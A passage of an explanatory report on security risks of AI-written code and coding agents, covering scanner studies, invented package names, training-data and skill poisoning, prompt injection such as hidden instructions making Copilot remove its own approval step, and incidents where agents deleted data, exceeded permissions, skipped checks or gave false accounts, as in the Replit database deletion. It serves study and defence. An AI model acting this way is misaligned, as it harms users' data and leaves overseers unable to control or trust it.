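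Using Copilot in the editor leaves almost no trace in commit records. In December 2024, 92,276 projects contained a Copilot instruction file, but fewer than 0.5% of commits carried any sign of the tool. When a developer accepts an inline suggestion by pressing Tab, the commit names only the developer. Commits from Copilot's cloud agent do identify it, and with 1,127,201 of them it was the most active agent in the October 2025 snapshot. Recent field studies of "Copilot" therefore probably mostly describe the cloud agent and reveal little about the inline suggestions that the early laboratory tests examined.

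Some traces are false. Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand and found that three-quarters of the commit-message matches from October 2025 were genuine, compared with about nine in ten in the April 2026 snapshot. Configuration files are weaker evidence of authorship because they show only that someone prepared the project for a tool. Of the projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had a commit that credited Claude.

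Much AI-written code probably has nothing to identify it as such. In projects with at least one identifiable agent commit, such commits made up 6.7% of non-bot activity in March 2026. A few months later, the professional developers in JetBrains' survey attributed nearly half of their work code to agents. Public projects and paid work differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. The "human" code in these studies therefore contains an unknown amount of AI-written code.

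*AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) searches for commits in which a developer blames an AI tool for the problem they are fixing. The search covered 17 tools and produced 914 commits for the researchers to inspect. This method finds problems that mattered to somebody, but it misses those that developers didn't notice, didn't trace to an AI tool or didn't attribute to one in the commit.

### What scanners find

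Several studies have run security scanners on code with such traces. Fu and colleagues collected snippets that developers had labelled as the work of Copilot or a similar tool, and Schreiber and Tippe collected whole files with similar labels. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers commits by five tools in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. *LLMVul* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) covers C and C++ functions. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) covers agents' pull requests that dealt with security, such as fixes for known vulnerabilities.

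| Study | Sample | Detector | Share flagged for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 733 snippets | CodeQL and other scanners | About 30% of Python snippets, 24% of JavaScript |
| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,703 files | CodeQL | 12.1% of files |
| Liu and colleagues | 302,579 commits | Semgrep | 1.7% of commits |
| Farhad and Dass | 21,430 functions | At least two of three detectors | 7.2% of functions |
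| Rabbi and colleagues | 675 pull requests | Semgrep | 15.4% of pull requests |

The Schreiber and Tippe figure comes from a summary by Surikov, who adds that Python files had the highest rate. The snippets that Fu and colleagues flagged covered 43 CWE types, so the problem extends beyond a few well-known flaws.

The rates differ partly because the studies count different things. A scanner can flag more in a whole file than in a commit that changes three lines. The samples are also uneven. One project supplied 29% of Farhad and Dass's functions, and 77 of the 1,540 they labelled vulnerable came from a Google repository of demonstration attacks, where dangerous code may be deliberate.

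Liu and colleagues scanned each file before and after a commit and counted a problem only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 problems, but 89% were untidy code, such as unused variables, and only 22,687 concerned security. The commits added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed, though a growing project would tend to show a net increase whoever wrote the code.

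About 23% of the problems that Liu and colleagues tracked were still in the latest version of the project. Developers did not necessarily find and fix the other 77%. The researchers searched every branch of each project, so some of these problems may never have been in the main version, and others may have disappeared when someone deleted or rewrote the code for an unrelated reason.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the flagged code was harmless. Copilot wrote Python code that passed a command to the operating system's shell, which Semgrep flags as a command injection risk. The command was fixed text, so no attacker could add to it, and a later commit removed the risky setting. In Microsoft's data-formulator project, by contrast, Copilot put a table name supplied by the user directly into a database query, much like the unsafe hotel search. That code stayed in the project for several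 weeks.

The researchers checked 99 warnings by hand and judged 86% of them valid. But they drew the sample from all types of problem, and fewer than 5% of the problems concerned security, so it probably contained only about five security warnings. That is too few to estimate reliably how many of the 22,687 security warnings are real vulnerabilities.

By my calculation from Rabbi and colleagues' results, Semgrep flagged 51 of the 354 pull requests that projects merged (14.4%) and 29 of the 219 that they rejected (13.2%). Reviewers were about as willing to merge flagged changes as unflagged ones, even when the subject was security. They may have missed real flaws or ignored warnings that didn't matter.

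The number of flagged pull requests is more informative than the number of warnings, because a few pull requests can produce many warnings. Of the 853 warnings, 306 concerned search patterns that can become very slow on hostile input, and 289 of those came from at most 15 rejected Copilot pull requests.

### Two hundred vibe-coded applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, went further than the scanner studies by testing suspected flaws against live websites. They began with 74,800 GitHub repositories that contained traces of Claude Code or of Lovable, a service that builds applications from a written description. They removed tutorials, poorly documented projects, and very small or very large projects, leaving 38,078.

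Deng and colleagues then kept a project only if an AI tool had made the first commit and written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications, 96% of them for the web. The median application had about 8,250 lines of code and just over eight days between its first and last commits. The researchers found 984 web applications running at a public address and chose 200 of them at random.

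The 90% rule establishes who wrote the code, but not whether anyone read it. Given the speed of the work, people probably didn't read the code carefully in most cases.

Deng and colleagues had Claude Code and Copilot each audit every application for flaws twice, using two different sets of security instructions. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced reduced the 11,150 reports to 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced whether a visitor's input could reach each flaw and tried to build a harmless test to run on the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then examined every remaining case, and both had to agree that an attacker could exploit it. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, or 56% of the candidates, so a count of unchecked reports would have overstated the total.

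Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed vulnerability, with a median of six among those 182. The researchers rated 18% of the vulnerabilities critical and 47% high. The most common problem, in 64% of applications, was broken access control, where the program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see or change something. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information this way. In another application, the sign-in code looked up the visitor's email address and let them in without a password, and a comment in the code marked the password check as something to add later.

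More than half of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) broke a security rule that the user had not stated in the request, such as the rule that passwords should be scrambled before they are stored. This fits the experiments in which developers rarely mentioned security to their assistants, but these vulnerabilities were in software that reached the public internet.

The 91% includes applications with only minor flaws, and 64 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities were failures to keep proper security records, which don't let an attacker in by themselves. Some of the applications had public addresses but were probably experiments, and may have had no users. Commercial products with private code may be better or worse. Escape.tech, a security company, found problems in 65% of more than 1,400 vibe-coded applications, according to the Malta Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Even that lower figure would mean flaws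 are common in this kind of software.

### Vulnerabilities in the public record

A vulnerability found in widely used software usually receives a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Each entry describes a specific flaw in a specific product, unlike the broader CWE categories. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker, links 78 catalogued vulnerabilities to AI-written code, 43 of them rated high or critical. The count covers 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026 and includes a few entries from GitHub's catalogue.

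According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the team's software finds the commit that fixed each vulnerability, then uses Git history to identify the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines. It searches that earlier commit for signs of 40 AI tools. If it finds any, a language model checks whether the commit caused the flaw or only changed the same file.

In one case, OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people can contact through messaging apps, was supposed to accept messages only from approved senders. The code for this check, which the tracker links to Claude Code, compared display names. Senders can change their display names, so an attacker could get past the check by copying an approved person's name.

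The team linked 78 of the 46,831 advisories it scanned to AI, or 0.17%, but that figure doesn't measure the share of vulnerabilities AI causes. Only 24% of the advisories had a fix that the team could trace, and many AI tools leave no signature. When the count was 74, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, gave an example in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao said OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and seemed largely vibe-coded, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. Zhao estimated the true total at 5 to 10 times the count, which would now mean roughly 400 to 800. That estimate extrapolates from projects like OpenClaw, which may be unusual.

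Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count of AI-linked vulnerabilities rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Developers were using agents more, but people were also finding more vulnerabilities of every kind. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 10,492 GitHub-reviewed advisories published in 2026 by 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the growth in CVE entries to cleared backlogs and closer scrutiny of projects that few people had examined before. The AI-linked count could therefore have risen without the code getting worse.

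Attackers are known to have used only a small share of catalogued vulnerabilities. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck found confirmed attacks on 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that people discovered with AI's help in the first half of 2026. AI didn't necessarily write these flaws, but the rate is about the same as for vulnerabilities overall. If it also applied to Georgia Tech's 78 vulnerabilities, about one would have a confirmed attack.

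Some flaws are hard to exploit. Exploiting one of the 78, in the encryption library wolfSSL, requires physically tampering with a chip. The number of confirmed attacks is a minimum, because victims may not notice a theft or may choose not to report it.

The CVE list is a particularly poor guide to the risk from vibe-coded websites. It mostly covers software that many people install, so a flaw in one clinic's booking site would rarely get an entry. A single entry can also cover many sites. Deng and colleagues cite a 2025 entry for weak database permissions that let strangers read users' data from sites built with Lovable.

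### Comparing AI-written and human code

These studies show that flawed AI-written code reaches real projects, but most of them, like the laboratory benchmarks, don't compare it with code written by people. Rabbi and colleagues scanned only agents' pull requests, and Deng and colleagues audited only AI-written applications, so neither study can show whether people would have done better or worse.

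A poorly chosen human baseline can be more misleading than no baseline. Deng and colleagues present their results beside figures from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the main risks to web applications. OWASP reports broken access control in 3.7% of applications, while Deng and colleagues found it in 64% of the vibe-coded ones. They warn against comparing the two figures directly because OWASP used different methods on a different range of software. A fair comparison would apply the same audit to human-written applications of similar size, age and purpose, whose developers had similar experience.

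The security company GitGuardian found passwords or other secrets in 3.2% of AI-assisted commits, compared with a baseline of 1.5%, according to the Malta Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. This is a reason for concern, but the tools may not be the cause. People who use AI may start more new projects, connect to more outside services or have less experience, and any of these could raise the rate.

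Khosravani and Mockus compared agents' commits with human commits in the same projects, which removes some of these differences, and their results mostly favour the agents. They measured how often developers reverted each group's commits and how often each group's commits came immediately before human bug fixes to the same files. If an agent made 30% of a project's commits and caused 30% of the bugs, its commits should come immediately before about 30% of those fixes. The researchers divided the actual share by the expected one, so a ratio below 1 means the agent's commits came before fewer fixes than expected.

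| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Bug-fix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

Khosravani and Mockus call the bug-fix ratios the weakest of their quality measures. Between 15% and 46% of recent commits were missing from the data, so the commit recorded just before a fix often wasn't the one that actually preceded it. The ratios also count only fixes made by people. If a developer asks Claude to repair Claude's own mistake, the mistake isn't counted. This must be common, since 55% of Claude Code's commits were bug fixes, compared with 42% of human ones.

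Missing data affects the revert figures less, though developers may give agents easier jobs. Neither measure separates security flaws from other bugs. The results are evidence against the idea that agents fill projects with obvious faults, but they provide little information about vulnerabilities that nobody has noticed.

Agents also help to remove vulnerabilities. Segal and colleagues found 448 GitHub advisories that referred to commits crediting a coding agent, most often Claude. They treat these as candidate fixes, since a credit doesn't establish which lines the agent wrote. Comparing the 448 with Georgia Tech's 78 doesn't show that agents fix far more flaws than they introduce, because Segal and colleagues' data run six months longer and a credited fix is easier to find than the origin of a flaw, which researchers have to trace through a project's history. Many of the vulnerabilities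 that agents are now fixing also predate these tools, while most agent-written code is too new for anyone to have examined it for long.

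## Can outsiders control what the tool suggests?

Most flaws in AI-written software are accidents, and an attacker has to find one before using it. An attacker who can influence the tool's suggestions can skip that search by publishing malware under a package name that models tend to invent, tampering with the code a model learns from, or leaving instructions in text that a coding agent will read. All of these attacks rely on a developer or an agent accepting the result without much checking.

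### Packages that models invent

Package hallucination occurs when a model recommends a software package that does not exist. Unless a model has a tool for looking up packages, it generates their names like any other text, so it can produce a plausible name that no published package has. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a model that apparently merged two real JavaScript tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into "react-codeshift".

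Models also confuse a package's name with the name programmers use for it in code. In Python, for example, people install the Pillow package but write `import PIL`. If tutorials mix up such names, every model trained on them can learn the same mistake.

When the tool suggests a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally just fails. But anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. If an attacker has registered the suggested name, the installation succeeds and can immediately run the attacker's code with the developer's privileges. Checking that the package exists doesn't help, because the attacker has already published it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

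The attack is worthwhile only if models keep inventing the same names. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested this on 16 models of the time. They took half their prompts from Stack Overflow questions and had a model write the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The tested models produced 576,000 code samples, which led to 2.23 million package recommendations, and 19.7% of these were for packages that didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for open-source ones.

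Spracklen and colleagues then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker could find the persistent names by asking a model the kinds of questions developers ask. Making the models less random did not solve the problem, since the wrong name was often the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

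### Invented packages in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented package. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with downloadable weights, did about as well as the others. The large gap that Spracklen and colleagues found between commercial and open models had therefore closed, at least among leading models.

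Churilov concludes that the best models have barely improved since 2024, but the two studies collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the model which packages its code needed, while Churilov took them from installation commands and import statements in the code itself. The method can change the results considerably. Churilov's earlier estimates were about a quarter higher, largely because they included some correct import statements mistaken for invented packages.

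Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop. Nearly half the packages that one of these small models recommended did not exist. An agent that looks up packages before recommending them should make far fewer such mistakes, but Churilov didn't test any agents.

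All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' tools at once. More than half of the names differ from a real package's name by one character, which makes them hard for a developer to spot. The registries do block some names, but PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 names on an earlier, longer list open to registration.

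### Have attackers used invented names?

Attackers seem to have made little use of these names so far. Churilov's models invented 2,282 names, and about six months later 25 of them (1.1%) had been registered. At least one of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to people protecting the name. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

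The 104 names shared by all five models were public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which let Churilov test whether attackers would use a ready-made list. Only one was registered in that time, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. The sample was small, so the test could have missed any increase smaller than about tenfold.

The react-codeshift case shows how an invented package name can spread without an attacker. In October 2025, a developer added 47 AI-written "skills" to a public project. Skills are files containing instructions for an agent on how to carry out a type of task, and at least two of these included an instruction to run react-codeshift. By January 2026, the instruction had spread to 237 repositories, mostly because people copied the whole project. Eriksen, a security researcher, registered the name with an empty package before anyone else did, and nobody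 was harmed. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, a burst typical of automated scanners, and then one to four a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions.

Download counts can exaggerate the danger. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early experiment in which the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under an invented name and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months. An unknown share of those will have come from scanners and from other registries making copies. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026) reports that a malicious package called unused-imports, which models confuse with a real one, still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026. But npm had already put the package under a security hold, which normally means replacing the malware with a harmless placeholder, so those downloads probably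 did no damage.

A test in August 2026 gives better evidence that the attack would work on real companies. Many websites now publish documentation for AI agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (2026) reports that researchers found such documentation on 120 domains pointing to names nobody had claimed. Agents inside corporate networks installed packages the researchers had registered. According to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026), an agent at a Fortune 500 company contacted the researchers' server in less than an hour. Because the wrong names were already in the documentation, even a model that never invented package names could have installed the researchers' packages.

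### Poisoned models and add-ons

Models learn from public code, and anyone can publish code. In a poisoning attack, someone plants insecure examples where a company is likely to collect training data, and links them to an ordinary word or phrase. The trained model behaves normally until a request contains that word or phrase, then suggests the insecure code. The attack is therefore hard to detect by testing the model.

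In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied whether developers would notice poisoned suggestions. They first surveyed 238 people, 89.5% of them students, although most had done some paid programming. About half said they often or always trusted tools that complete code as they type, compared with 12% for tools that write code from a description. The completion tool respondents used most was IntelliSense, which mainly fills in names and parameters, so there was less to distrust. Of those who replied to a follow-up email, 92% were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks.

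For the laboratory study, Oh and colleagues recruited 30 professional developers from three companies and divided them into three groups of ten. One group had a tool that generated code from a description, another had a tool that completed code, and the third had neither. The researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools without telling the participants. Each person wrote Python code to encrypt social security numbers, search a student database and look up a website's network address.

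| Flaw in the finished code | Poisoned generation tool | Poisoned completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption method | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In the generation group, 33 of the 34 flaws came from code the poisoned tool had suggested. These developers typically skimmed the suggestion, checked that it produced the right output and moved on. All eight security specialists who had either poisoned tool also chose an insecure key.

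The developers without a tool weren't necessarily more careful. For the encryption task, four of them started from the same web page, which happened to contain a safe example. For the address lookup, most used a Python function that is safe by default. But on the database task, nine out of ten wrote code that allowed SQL injection, the same number as in the generation group. The completion group also tended to start with a web search, which may be why they accepted fewer of the planted suggestions.

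No group used a clean version of the same model. The model was small by current standards and would probably have suggested some insecure code even without poisoning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of using a weak assistant. The tasks also had nothing to do with the participants' real work, and one security specialist said they ignored security because they lacked time. The study is still good evidence that developers accept insecure code that works.

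The study by Oh and colleagues also doesn't show that an outsider could poison Copilot. The researchers trained the model themselves, whereas a real attacker would need to get enough poisoned examples into a dataset they don't control, and past any filtering by the company that owns it.

Poisoning an agent's add-ons is easier, because the attacker only has to persuade someone to install one. The security company Snyk examined publicly shared add-ons called skills and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, designed to steal passwords, send out data or give an attacker continued access. Eight of the malicious skills were still available on ClawHub, a skill-sharing site, when Snyk published its findings. A skill looks like documentation, so a developer may not think to review it as code.

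### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in material a model reads so that the model will follow them. This resembles the SQL injection in the hotel example, but language models have no safeguard as dependable as a parameterised query. The developer's request, the project's files and any web pages all reach the model as text, and the model has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. Training makes models better at this but can't guarantee that they get it right.

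Planted text could at worst make an early completion tool suggest bad code, which the developer still had a chance to read. A coding agent can act on the text before there is any finished code to review.

Copilot had a flaw of this kind in 2025 (CVE-2025-53773). Microsoft wrote the official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), which describes it as a command injection flaw that let an unauthorised attacker run code on the user's machine. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 and published the fix in August 2025. The record lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14 as affected, up to update 17.14.12.

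The record doesn't explain how text could lead to a command. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, Copilot could change a project's files without the user's approval, including a file of editor settings, and instructions hidden in source code could make it do so. Such settings can determine which commands Copilot may run without asking. An attacker who got Copilot to change them could therefore remove the approval step and then have it run commands. Even a developer with no approval fatigue, who read every prompt with care, would have been exposed, because the prompts would have stopped appearing. (The settings file that Wiz describes belongs to Visual Studio Code, a separate editor that the official record doesn't mention.)

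The attack required some action by the user, so an attacker couldn't compromise a computer just because Copilot was installed. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025), which reproduces Microsoft's assessment, rates the flaw "Important" and exploitation "less likely", and lists no known exploitation. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, but it made that entry only a day after the flaw became public.

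### How often does prompt injection work?

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios, which Anthropic didn't see beforehand, and ran each one ten times. Each scenario contained text planted to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data.

| Product and mode | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
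|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks off | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Over 720 runs, the Codex figures correspond to 42 successful attacks with an AI reviewer checking the agent's actions and 137 without one. Claude resisted nearly every attack even with the checks off, so the test gives little evidence of how much Claude Code's classifier adds.

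The lack of successful attacks is less conclusive than 720 runs might suggest. Each of the 72 scenarios was attempted ten times, and attempts at the same scenario will often end the same way, so the evidence is closer to 72 independent tests than to 720. With no successes in 72 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 4% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Trajectory Labs had also tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would tune them against the current product.

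Anthropic chose what to commission and had a commercial interest in the results, as it did with its planted-command experiment. The evaluation didn't include Copilot, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the only OpenAI model in the published comparison. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs that lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. This probably matters most for Codex, since OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

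Other tests have found agents much easier to attack. *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a July 2026 benchmark in which Singh, Yang and Chen hid malicious requests in issues, the bug reports and feature requests that developers assign to agents. In 4,176 runs on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every safeguard. Malicious issues are harder to defend against than malicious web pages because the developer has told the agent to act on the issue. The agent has to recognise which instructions the developer wouldn't want, since it can't ignore them all.

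The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that got both Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in Auto-review to run code when a user asked them to check someone else's code for security problems. The attack worked on models including Claude Sonnet 5, which had a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs evaluation. The software versions may have differed, but a perfect score on one set of attacks doesn't make a model immune to others.

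Criminals are trying this too. Hyrax's *Prompt Injection Is Architectural. Your Model Can't Save You* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found two active campaigns aimed at coding agents. In Zscaler's tests, four of 26 models made payments to an attacker's account after reading hidden instructions on a website. These findings don't show how many users lost money.

### Combining invented names with hidden instructions

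To use prompt injection, an attacker has to get their text in front of the agent. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's own mistakes can lead the agent to that text. Developers often ask an agent to download a project by name without saying which GitHub account owns it. The agent has to work out the owner, and the models frequently guessed wrong for projects that had recently become popular. An attacker who registers the wrongly guessed address can put instructions there for the agent to read.

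The researchers tested this on several products, with harmless stand-ins for malware. Copilot Chat, running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, downloaded their project instead of the real one in 7 of 20 attempts and ran their code all seven times. The attack's success rate against the other coding tools ranged from 20% to 65%. These rates don't apply to downloads in general, because the attacks mainly used one project, librepods, and models identified the owners of long-established projects much more reliably. Several of the models are also now old. A developer can avoid this version of the attack by giving the agent the project's full address.

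## What damage have coding agents done by exceeding their task?

A coding agent can do serious damage without an attacker's help. When Anthropic introduced its permission classifier in March 2026, it gave four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be "overeager", meaning that it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it finds. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. An attacker may redirect it through prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it was not seeing this in practice.

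Overreach and honest mistakes can look the same to the person who loses data. Suppose a developer asks an agent to free some disk space, and it deletes a folder of photographs. The agent overreached if it had identified them as photographs, but made a mistake if it took them for temporary files. Better information would have prevented only the mistake. Several of the best-documented cases involve both overreach and mistakes.

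### Why a small task can reach so far

Like any program the developer starts, an agent running outside a sandbox can usually access the developer's other files and saved keys, even when its task involves only one folder. A service that receives a valid key usually can't detect whether a person or an agent sent it.

The same command can also do much more damage in one project than in another. Suppose a developer asks an agent to change a database table, and the agent finds the database's address in the project's settings file. It runs the same command whether that address leads to a test copy on the laptop or to the live database that customers use. If someone has left the live address in the file, a change meant as a test alters real data.

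### What went wrong in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. About 70% came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a public vulnerability database. The researchers left out cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

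Agents overwrote files in 44% of the reports of harm or a demonstrated attack, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of these reports. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss and 31% were easy to repair. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

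The researchers then looked for causes in all 290 reports. Many reports had several causes, so the numbers below add up to more than 290. The harness is the software that surrounds the model, runs its commands and enforces the tool's rules.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Model | 168 |
| – took the wrong action | 130 |
| – did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| – followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |
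| Harness | 218 |
| – protections failed | 147 |
| – rules were too rigid for the task | 130 |
| User review | 105 |
| – user had approved actions automatically | 80 |
| – approval prompt was uninformative | 31 |

Some damage came from small technical errors. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`. In the shell, an unquoted `~` stands for the user's home folder, so the command deleted that folder instead. In other cases, the agent did more than it was asked. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code.

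Instructions to be careful didn't reliably prevent this. In 28 reports, the tool had condensed a long session to save space and dropped the user's instruction from the model's input, so a model better at following instructions would not have solved the problem.

The harness's rules often had gaps too. In 77 reports, they covered the tool's built-in functions but not the shell. An agent that couldn't open a file with the built-in reader could print the same file with the `cat` command. Other rules were so strict that people switched them off. One Cursor user disabled the protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

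Failures of user review contributed to the incidents in 105 reports, a little over a third of the total. Six of these involved both automatic approval and an uninformative prompt, 74 involved only automatic approval, and 25 involved only an uninformative prompt. In those 25, even a user who read the whole prompt could not have known what the command would do. A prompt would not necessarily have prevented the 74 incidents with automatic approval alone, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command when they saw one.

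These figures show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. Nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from, and people are more likely to write about a wiped drive than an uneventful session. They also have little reason to file a report when an approval prompt lets them stop a bad command, so the collection can't show how often review succeeds. It also can't be used to rank the tools. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, but Claude Code's users may run it more freely or report problems more often. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand and had an agent label the rest, then reviewed its work, so some of the categories depend partly on a model's initial labels.

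### Inside Anthropic

Companies seldom publish their own agents' mistakes, but Anthropic has described three from an internal log. Claude deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server after misinterpreting an instruction. It uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. It also tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database (one in live use). Anthropic classes all three as overreach. It doesn't say how much damage they did or how many other entries the log contains.

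Anthropic also adapted five examples from the log to show what its classifier should block.

| Request or situation | What the agent did | Why it needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them | The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine |
| Sign-in error during a task | Searched settings for other access tokens | The tokens may have been for a different task |
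| "Cancel my job" | Chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it | The job may have belonged to someone else |
| Debugging a script | Prepared to post the script on an outside code-sharing site | The script may have been confidential |
| A failed check before releasing software | Tried again with an option that skips the check | The release could affect shared systems |

Code review probably wouldn't have caught any of these five, since they were actions rather than code. Requiring the user to approve actions could have caught them, but only if the user read closely. `git branch -d old-login` deletes a branch from the developer's computer, while `git push origin --delete old-login` deletes it from the shared server. Someone who had just asked for a clean-up might easily approve the second command.

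In August 2026, Anthropic described three more actions by Claude that the classifier had stopped inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

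The billing case is the easiest to catch, because the request and the role plainly don't match. The shutdown is harder to catch, since someone hours into a session may have lost track of which jobs are still needed. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the classifier, and it doesn't report how many similar actions got through. The examples are still useful evidence of overreach, because the company is describing its own model in its own systems and has little reason to exaggerate its misbehavior.

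### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build and host applications by describing them. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to the live system. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

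SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had instructed the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". But the freeze and this instruction were only text that the model was supposed to follow. The agent still had access to the database, so it could delete data without Lemkin's approval. Replit could have stopped the deletion by keeping the agent's development work separate from live data. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that separation, along with better tools for undoing changes and a planning-only mode.

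Replit did not dispute what had happened. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on who recovered it. Fortune reports that Lemkin did so manually after the agent told him that restoring the database wouldn't work. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an article, based on an interview with Masad, that credits Replit with the recovery and says the episode was "not a catastrophic software failure".

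The agent's explanation that it "panicked" when it saw empty results was repeated in much of the coverage, but it deserves little weight. When asked why it did something, a model writes a plausible answer that may not match what led to the action, and this agent had just been wrong about the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing this, they would have challenged what the agent said about the database.

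### Amazon's disputed outages

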